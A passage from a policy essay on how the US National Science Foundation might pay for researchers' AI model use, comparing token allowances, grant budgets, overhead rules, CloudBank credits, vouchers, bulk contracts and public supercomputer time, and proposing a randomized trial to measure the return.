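OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 tasks (3%), and the other four models solved none. At the full budget, 68 attempts cost $20,400, so each of Astra's solutions cost about $10,000. A mathematician who didn't know which model to use and paid for all five would have spent $102,000, or $51,000 per solution.

OpenAI's price of under $2,000 for each of its ten solutions contrasts with these figures, although the problems were different. The experiment may overstate the cost of a proof, since a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean. Stronger models have come out since the summer, so the price is probably lower now. And $10,000 isn't much for a solution that, by Bloom's criterion, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

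People have to check whether a result is new as well as correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Human experts went through the output and confirmed answers to 13 of the problems. Five of the answers seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it doesn't justify paying as much as for a new one.

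### What else could the money do?

If NSF gave 100,000 researchers $2,000 each a year for AI, the programme would cost $200 million a year. That is about 2.8% of the $7,176.5 million in NSF's research account in fiscal 2026, and about four fifths of what the agency's office for shared computing had in 2025.

The natural comparison is with graduate students, who do much of the daily work in American science. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship pays a student $37,000 a year and gives the university $16,000 towards the cost of their education, for a total of $53,000. A student on an ordinary research grant can cost more, because the university adds overhead.

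| Use of $200 million | What it buys |
|---|---|
| $2,000 of AI use each | One year for 100,000 researchers |
| Graduate students at $53,000 | About 3,800 student-years |
| Research grants of $500,000 | 400 grants |
| Projects the size of the HAWK attack | The tokens for 2,000 attempts |

If a researcher's time is worth $60 an hour, each $2,000 allowance pays for itself by saving 33 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a week. Most researchers can already save that much time with a free or cheap subscription, so NSF would be paying for whatever the allowance adds beyond that, which for an ordinary user could be close to nothing.

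Paying for tokens is easier to justify for a lab that has run out of free use. Three graduate students cost $159,000 a year. Spending another $5,000 on tokens is worthwhile if it raises what they produce by about 3%, and many labs with serious work for agents would probably achieve that. Spending $53,000 on tokens instead of a fourth student is a harder choice. The student may produce less in the first year than an agent would, but will learn to run experiments, to notice when an agent is wrong and eventually to lead a lab.

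NSF has little money to spare at the moment. It cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025 and made fewer new ones than in a typical year. Under the cuts that the administration has requested for fiscal 2027, the $200 million programme would take 5% of the agency's budget. The directorates that fund biology, physics and other fields would already be shrinking, and would lose still more unless Congress added new money. Mathematics has some of the most spectacular AI results, but it has also had the steep cut in federal funding that Scientific American reported. A mathematics department that can't afford to bring people together would probably prefer cash to AI access.

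### A trial that would measure the return

NSF could learn much more by giving tokens to some labs at random and comparing them with the others. It would invite applications from labs that had outgrown the free offers. Reviewers would reject the weak proposals, and NSF would divide the rest into three groups by lottery. One group would get tokens, another would get cash of equal value to spend on any research cost, and the third would get nothing extra.

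The lottery removes the selection problem, because the labs in the three groups should be similar on average in talent, wealth and enthusiasm for AI. The cash group is included because a funder could simply give larger grants instead. If labs given cash do just as well as labs given tokens, NSF has no reason to restrict the money to tokens.

The size of the award affects whether a trial can detect its benefit. Suppose labs publish five papers a year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much labs differ) of five. A trial would need about 390 labs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one paper, or 20%. Taking account of each lab's past output could cut that to about 200. But detecting a 3% difference would take more than 17,000 labs per group, so a trial of $5,000 awards couldn't show whether they paid for themselves.

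Larger awards avoid this problem. If each lab gets $30,000 a year, about a fifth of the cost of three students, the award has to raise output by about a fifth to be worthwhile, and a trial of ordinary size can detect an increase that large. With 200 labs in each group, giving one group tokens and another cash would cost $24 million over two years, or 12% of the programme's $200 million annual budget.

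NSF would have to publish the outcomes it planned to measure before the lottery, so that nobody could search through fifty results afterwards and announce the flattering one. The number of papers shouldn't be the main outcome, because language models make papers easier to write. A better choice would be to have each lab submit its three best pieces of work, and to have experts in the field score them without knowing which group the lab was in. Other useful outcomes would be:

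- how many published analyses still gave the same answer when an outsider reran them
- how similar the labs' topics became
- how many hours people spent checking the models' work
- how much each lab spent on AI in total, including failed attempts and money from other sources

The analysis should count every lab in the group the draw assigned it to, even if the lab never used its tokens. Leaving out the labs that didn't use them would bring back the selection problem, because the labs that remained would be the ones for which the tokens worked. Some labs without an award would buy tokens anyway, which is fine, because NSF wants to know what its own money adds to what researchers already have.

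OpenAI's lottery for its first free places could have supported a cheap version of this trial by comparing winners with losers, but the company offered tens of thousands more places within four months.

A two-year trial would have limits too. It would measure the models of 2027 and 2028, and it might end before a field biologist had results. It would also provide little evidence about rare breakthroughs. If one lab in a thousand made a discovery as important as the HAWK attack each year, 200 labs would make fewer than one such discovery on average over the two years, and which group it came from would be a matter of luck.

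For large awards aimed at such discoveries, NSF could require researchers to register each project's problem and budget before starting, and to report the outcome whether or not the attempt works. After a few hundred attempts, the agency could divide its total spending, including the cost of the experts' time, by the number of results that passed checking. No AI company has published this cost per result for its own research.

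## Choosing a way to pay and the terms of access

A lab that needs $10,000 of tokens could charge them to its research grant, apply for cloud credits, spend a voucher, use an account the funder bought in bulk, or run an open-weight model on a public machine. These routes differ in who has to agree, how long the decision takes, and who pays if the work uses more tokens than planned.

### Tokens as a line in the grant budget

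American researchers can already ask for tokens in an NSF proposal. Reviewers and NSF staff judge the request with the rest of the proposal, usually in about six months. A lab that already has a grant can get tokens faster. NSF's *Allowability of Costs* lets a university transfer money between budget categories if the project needs it, so a lab that planned to spend $5,000 on chemicals can spend it on tokens once its university agrees.

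NSF pays no more than the amount in the award, even if costs rise, so the lab has to cover any overrun with money from another part of the grant or from the university. Applicants can't easily add a safety margin either. *Additional Summary Information on Specific Costs*, the New School's guide for its researchers, lists contingency funds as generally not allowed. This makes it difficult to budget for work with agents, whose cost can double from one run to the next. The best an applicant can do is run a pilot and budget for the average cost.

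The rules on what a grant can pay for come from 2 CFR 200, a set of government-wide regulations that NSF applies through its policy guide. eCFR's *Cost Principles*, the official online text, lists the conditions a cost has to meet to be allowable. The most important ones for tokens are:

- **Reasonable.** A prudent person would have paid that much in the circumstances. A lab that paid $4,160 for document summaries when a $72 model writes them equally well would struggle to defend the bill.
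- **Allocable.** The project benefits from the purchase and pays in proportion to that benefit.
- **Consistent.** If the university normally pays for something out of overhead, it can't also charge it directly to a grant in similar circumstances.
- **Documented and on time.** The university has records of the cost, and the lab incurred it during the grant's budget period.

A cost isn't forbidden just because the regulations don't mention it. Under the eCFR's *General Provisions for Selected Items of Cost*, the university should treat it like similar items.

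An API bill can meet these conditions fairly easily. The lab creates a separate API key (the password its programs use) for each grant, and the company's monthly statement then shows what each project used. The right place for the cost in the budget is less obvious. NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* has a line for computer services, but only for universities whose policy is to charge them as direct costs, and with a justification based on the university's established rates. That wording suits a campus computing centre better than a bill from Anthropic. A lab could instead use the line for other direct costs, which covers contracts for goods and services.

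### Why subscriptions fit badly

Suppose a scientist pays $200 a month for a subscription and spends 50% of their time using it on an NSF project, 20% on another grant and 30% on teaching. The NSF grant should pay $100, the other grant $40 and the university $60. But the bill is $200 regardless of use, so the university has no record for splitting it. Counting messages wouldn't help much, because one long agent job can use more computing than a month of chat.

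When projects overlap so much that the proportions are impossible to work out, the regulations let the university divide the cost on any reasonable basis that it documents, such as the share of the scientist's research time on each grant. It can't charge the whole subscription to whichever grant has money left. The accounting for a $200-a-month subscription could easily cost more than the subscription itself.

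An annual plan can also outlast the grant that pays for it. If a lab buys a $2,400 annual subscription three months before its grant ends, $1,800 of that pays for the nine months afterward. NSF tells universities not to buy equipment or restock supplies just to use up money at the end of a grant.

NSF's rule for laptops is looser and lets a grant pay for a computing device that is essential to the project, even if the researcher also uses it for other things, as long as the cost is allocable. NSF could extend that rule to AI subscriptions, which cost about as much as a laptop. Fellowships are simpler still, because the cost principles don't apply to them. NSF could add a fixed AI allowance to its graduate fellowships, and students could buy a subscription without splitting the cost between research and other uses.

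The University of Iowa objects to subscriptions for another reason, which is that they count as prepayments. *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models* (Zumbach and McGuire, 2025), sent to the university's researchers in July 2025, classifies bulk purchases of tokens the same way. Researchers can't charge either to two categories of grant money, which the university calls funds 500 and 510. The guidance recommends paying as you go for all types of funding, so that the lab incurs the cost when it uses the tokens.

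This is a sensible way to keep a grant from paying for tokens that nobody uses, but it can be hard to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have often asked small API customers to load credits before using them, and a cautious accountant might count even a $50 top-up that a lab spends within the week as a bulk purchase. A university could solve the problem by paying the company from its own funds and charging each grant afterwards for what it used. Florida State University has similar rules for reserved computing. Under its *Guidance on Direct Charging Normalized Compute Unit (NCU) Services to Federally-Funded Projects* (2013), staff check that a project has actually used the computing it is charged for. If the university gets a bulk discount, federal grants have to get their share of it.

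Some universities may be stricter than Iowa. In October 2026, the machine-learning researcher David Pfau posted that a university had refused to let grant money cover tokens. His account alone doesn't show how common such refusals are. But universities have good reason to be cautious, because if an audit disallows the costs, the university has to repay the government with interest, even though the scientist got the benefit of the tokens.

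A university can reduce that risk by asking NSF for written agreement before it spends the money, but thousands of requests about the same $2,000 expense would waste everyone's time. NSF could instead publish one page explaining that tokens are an acceptable direct cost, where they go in the budget and what records to keep. This would probably help ordinary users more than a new programme, at almost no cost.

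### Rules that may soon change

The regulations may change before NSF writes any such page. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a major rewrite. The current rule on subscriptions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Memberships, subscriptions, and professional activity costs*, covers business, professional and technical periodicals. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would allow costs under that heading only if they were necessary to meet the award's requirements and the agency had approved them in advance. OMB's explanation doesn't mention AI, but a university that read "subscription" broadly might start asking for approval of every ChatGPT account, so per-token billing would be safer.

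OMB would also bar grant money from supporting collaborations, agreements or activities with certain foreign countries and entities, unless a statute or the agency made an exception. This might prevent a lab from buying tokens directly from DeepSeek. It is less likely to affect a lab that downloaded DeepSeek's model and ran it in the United States. Universities would still want clear guidance, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

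Long commitments would become riskier too. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements* (2026), agencies could suspend awards for up to 90 days and would have broader power to end them. A lab with a one-year contract for tokens would then have to try to cancel it.

Congress has blocked OMB from finalising the rule until 11 December 2026. NSF has been drafting its own replacement for the policy guide and, according to EDUCAUSE Review, hoped to introduce it in the first half of fiscal 2027. The early draft borrowed from OMB's proposal. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by an association of biologists, reports that NSF has since removed the provisions based only on that proposal. For now, the 2024 guide still applies, with supplements.

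### How overhead changes the price

A university with an indirect cost rate of 55% adds $5,500 to a $10,000 token bill. This rate applies to modified total direct costs, which include salaries, supplies and services but exclude equipment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Modified Total Direct Cost (MTDC)* (2017). CloudBank, an NSF-funded programme that gives researchers access to commercial clouds, carries no indirect costs.

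| What the lab gets for $10,000 | Overhead at 55% | Total cost to NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens charged to a grant | $5,500 | $15,500 |
| Four desktop computers at $2,500 each | $5,500 | $15,500 |
| One server that counts as equipment | $0 | $10,000 |
| Cloud services through CloudBank | $0 | $10,000 |

Overhead applies to the desktops because each costs little enough to count as a supply. Under the NSF guide still in use, a computer counts as equipment if it will last more than a year and costs at least $5,000, or meets the university's own threshold, if that is lower. The government-wide rules raised the $5,000 figure to $10,000 in 2024. A $7,000 workstation may therefore be equipment at one university and a supply at another, where overhead would add $3,850 to the cost to the grant. Servers with several AI chips cost far more than either threshold, so they count as equipment under both.

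The exemption gives labs a reason to buy hardware even when tokens would be cheaper. If a project could use either $40,000 of tokens or a $55,000 server, 55% overhead would raise the tokens' cost to the grant to $62,000. The lab would save $7,000 of its grant by buying the server, even though the server's price is $15,000 higher and the university also has to power and house it. In the first break-even example, a lab needed 3 billion tokens a month to justify its own machine. Adding 55% overhead only to the API price lowers that figure to 1.9 billion. The effect is smaller if some of the machine's monthly cost is staff time, which also carries overhead.

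NSF has some protection against this. Its guide normally excludes general-purpose computers from direct funding, and a scientific computer has to be necessary for the project and not otherwise reasonably available. A programme officer could therefore ask why a lab can't use an API or a public machine, but would have to notice the problem in each proposal.

Universities can't simply waive the overhead. NSF requires them to use the rate they have negotiated with the government, unless the call for proposals sets a different one. It treats charging a lower rate as a violation of its cost-sharing policy. According to NSF, a university without a negotiated rate can charge up to 15%, which would raise the $10,000 bill to $11,500.

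Overhead pays for things such as laboratories and the people who process invoices, but spending another $10,000 on tokens doesn't create $5,500 of extra work for a university. The regulations already limit overhead on subawards (parts of a project that another institution carries out) to the first $50,000 of each one. If the same limit applied to tokens, buying $100,000 of them would cost a grant $127,500 instead of $155,000. The university would still recover some of its costs, and the lab would have less reason to buy a server it didn't need.

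### Cloud credits through a broker

CloudBank gives a project an award in dollars to spend on commercial cloud services. *CiDeR Resource Detail*, from ACCESS's catalogue of computers, lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as the suppliers. CloudBank sets up the accounts and manages the money, so the bill does not go through the researcher's grant. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, NSF's cooperative agreement with CloudBank waives indirect costs.

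Researchers originally had to hold a grant from NSF's computing directorate. NSF's *Cloud Computing for CISE Grantees*, a notice since archived, let them apply at any time of year with a technical justification and a cost estimate, and CloudBank reviewed the request in consultation with NSF. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2022) quoted an NSF officer promising an answer "in weeks, not months". The process was meant to let researchers get computing when they needed it without having to predict the amount in their proposals, and token use is at least as hard to predict.

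NSF later gave CloudBank $20 million to expand, and researchers in many fields now apply through ACCESS or NAIRR. The new version includes access to AI models as well as raw computing. The big cloud companies also sell other firms' models. Amazon sells Claude, for example, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's. A chemist could therefore, in principle, use a proprietary model through CloudBank without arguing with the university about whether tokens are a supply.

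NSF expects this small programme to support about 500 projects a year for five years. Even if all $20 million went on cloud services, that would average $8,000 per project per year. Awards through ACCESS's smallest tier can reach $10,000 a year, according to Clemson University's *CloudBank*. An award of that size would have covered about a tenth of the tokens for the attack on HAWK, but it would be plenty for a lab that wants to run 40,000 documents through Fable 5.2 twice.

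Because the award is a fixed number of dollars, a lab that needs more has to apply again or pay for the rest itself. CloudBank monitors spending and gives project leaders budgeting tools, which reduces the risk that an agent left running over a weekend will use up the award. San Diego State University's *CloudBank* lists health records protected by federal privacy law among the data the service doesn't support.

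CloudBank is probably the best existing route for heavy API users. It charges no overhead, offers several suppliers and doesn't make applicants guess their needs a year ahead. Supporting 5,000 labs at $8,000 each would cost $40 million a year before staff costs, a fifth of the $200 million needed to give 100,000 researchers $2,000 each.

### Vouchers

A voucher lets the researcher choose the supplier but restricts the money to one kind of purchase. The funder decides who qualifies, and if the rules are simple it can issue vouchers within days, because nobody has to review a technical plan. The holder pays for anything beyond the voucher's value. NSF's advisers rejected such a scheme for supercomputers in 1995, partly because they feared nobody would pool enough money to buy a large machine. That objection is weaker for API access, which a lab can buy in small amounts, but it still applies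 to a shared public service that needs steady funding.

Chinese cities have used computing vouchers on a large scale. By early 2024, at least 17 city governments had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. In 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers for computing, plus 300 million for using models and 100 million for training data. Companies can end up claiming much less than the city offered.

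A science funder might copy Shenzhen in paying only part of the cost of computing. The city announced up to 500 million yuan a year for companies that rent computing to train models. It pays up to half of each contract, or 60% for start-ups, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. Because the company pays the rest, it has a reason to compare prices and avoid renting more than it needs.

The Chinese schemes are mainly meant to help companies, and often the local computing industry too, so NSF couldn't learn much from their results about the benefit to science. Cost sharing would also work differently in a university, because a start-up that expects to make money can afford to pay half but a mathematician without a grant can't. NSF could cover the first $1,000 in full and, say, 80% of the next $9,000. A lab that used the full $10,000 would pay $1,800 and would notice if an agent was wasting tokens.

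A voucher programme would also need firm rules on what vouchers can buy. If labs can spend vouchers only on API access, they may choose an API for work that a free public machine could do just as well. Letting labs also spend vouchers at public centres would remove that bias and give the centres some income from labs that prefer them.

### A bulk purchase by the funder

NSF could also buy access for all researchers, as Frazier wants the Treasury to do for the whole population. The agency would choose one or more suppliers, negotiate a price and hand out accounts. Setting this up would take a long time, because companies would compete for the contract and could challenge the result. After that, researchers might get an account the day they ask for one.

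The contract determines who pays when researchers use more than expected. Under a flat fee per person, the company loses money on heavy users and will impose limits. If NSF pays by the token, it must cover the extra use unless it sets limits itself.

A discount saves money only if it is larger than the share of accounts that nobody uses. Suppose NSF negotiates 20% off a $2,000 account and buys 100,000 of them for $160 million. If 30% of the accounts go unused, the agency pays about $2,286 for each one in use, which is more than the full price. Many researchers already have free or university accounts, so the unused share could be higher than 30%.

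NSF could avoid that risk and still get much of the benefit by negotiating prices and terms that labs could use, without committing to buy anything. One contract could settle how long the company keeps labs' data, whether it can train on them and how much notice it gives before retiring a model. Universities would have fewer separate agreements to review, and labs would pay only for what they used.

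### Time on public machines

An allocation, like CloudBank, isn't charged to the lab's grant, so there is no overhead and no argument about allocability. ACCESS staff approve small requests at any time, and a committee reviews the largest requests every six months. If a project uses up its allocation, its jobs stop or wait until someone approves more. An overrun therefore delays the researcher's work but doesn't change the public centre's budget.

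This protects the funder from unexpected bills, but it can frustrate a lab with a deadline. Proprietary models such as Fable 5.2 also aren't available on public machines.

The European Union also allocates public machines through its EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pays for supercomputers together with national governments and distributes the EU's share of the time. Scientists can apply for free access through several kinds of competitive call. EuroHPC has also introduced a starter award of 5,000 GPU-hours for AI companies and promises a decision within two working days. Firms experienced with such machines can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours in about four working days. A starter award would keep an eight-chip server busy for 26 days, and renting that much time would cost $13,000 at the $2.60 per chip-hour used in the B200 example.

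A Shenzhen company with a voucher can rent whatever computing suits it, which creates business for commercial suppliers, but it must first find the money for its share of the cost. A European company with an allocation pays nothing but must use the public machines that EuroHPC offers, which keeps them busy. Neither design is obviously better, and the choice should depend on whether the country has spare capacity. If public chips are idle, an allocation costs little extra. If every machine has a long queue, another allocation only delays someone else, while a voucher brings in new supply.

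EuroHPC's speed in granting access is worth copying however funders pay, because a lab that waits six months for permission to try a model may find that a better one has replaced it.

### How these schemes go wrong

Most of the likely problems are easy to see in records that funders and suppliers already keep. Funders can guard against each with a sentence or two in the terms of the award.

| Problem | Warning sign | Term of award |
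|---|---|---|
| Credits go unspent | A lab has used less than a quarter halfway through | Release credits in instalments and return unused ones to the pool |
| A few people use most of a shared budget | One account's use jumps while others hit their limits | Set a daily limit per person, with more on application |
| Prices change during the grant | The pilot job now costs much more or less than in the budget | Make awards in dollars and let labs change models |
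| A lab depends on one vendor | It has never run its work on another model | Let labs use several suppliers and require a small test on a second model |
| Nobody knows which model version produced a result | Papers name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" | Require a record of the version, date, settings and prompts |

**Unspent credits** are likely in the first year. Researchers used less than a quarter of the supercomputer hours that NSF allocated in fiscal 1985, and then learned how to use the rest. A funder shouldn't cancel awards because of low early use, since some labs will still be hiring a student or cleaning their data. It could release a quarter of the credits every three months and let a lab carry one instalment forward, because a strict deadline would encourage people to waste tokens at the end of each quarter. Labs that return credits early shouldn't get smaller awards next time, since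 that would discourage labs from returning them.

**Heavy users** are a problem only when they share a budget that one runaway agent can empty. Bulk work is one of the best reasons to have a public service, and at Argonne, 49 bulk jobs generated most of the tokens. Dartmouth College gives each person 2,000 credits a day for commercial models, and expensive models use them up faster, according to Dartmouth's *How do I check my available credits?*. People or classes that need more credits can ask for them. A daily limit like this prevents accidental overspending without making ordinary users write a proposal. Large projects should have their own awards, with an automatic stop when the money runs out.

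Dollars are a better unit for awards than tokens, because companies divide text into tokens differently and a million tokens from one model may cover less text than a million from another. A lab with a dollar award also benefits when prices fall, but it can buy less when they rise. At Fable 5.2's average price of $11.56 per million tokens, $10,000 buys 865 million tokens. If the price rises by a quarter, the same amount buys 692 million. An award of 865 million tokens would protect the lab from that increase, but NSF would have to find another $2,500. For a project that runs several years, the funder could set the next year's amount by rerunning the pilot job at current prices.

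**Lock-in** to one supplier often develops through convenience. A student writes the lab's software for one company's API, and three years later nobody in the lab knows how to change it. Letting labs spend an award with any supplier doesn't help if they can't move their work. A cheap precaution is to run 1% of each large job on a second model. For the 40,000-document job, that is 400 documents, which would cost about $42 with Fable 5.2 or much less with an open-weight model. This shows whether the alternative works and gives a rough check on the first model's answers. Labs should also keep copies of their prompts and results on their own disks.

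Failing to record which version of a model was used does the most lasting damage, because nobody can reconstruct the record after the company has retired the model. API replies usually include the model's name, so software can log it automatically along with the date and settings. Some names point to whichever version is newest, so the lab should request a fixed version where the company offers one. For open-weight models, the lab can publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These methods work poorly for chat subscriptions, where the company may switch models without the user noticing. A funder could therefore allow subscriptions for writing and coding but require API access or an open-weight model when the model's answers are the research data.

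These terms should be stricter for larger awards. A $500 award needs only a spending limit and a note of the model version. For a $100,000 award, a funder can reasonably require a pilot, a second model, quarterly instalments and a report that includes the failed attempts. If NSF demanded all of that from everyone, researchers with small needs would pay for their own subscriptions, as many already do.
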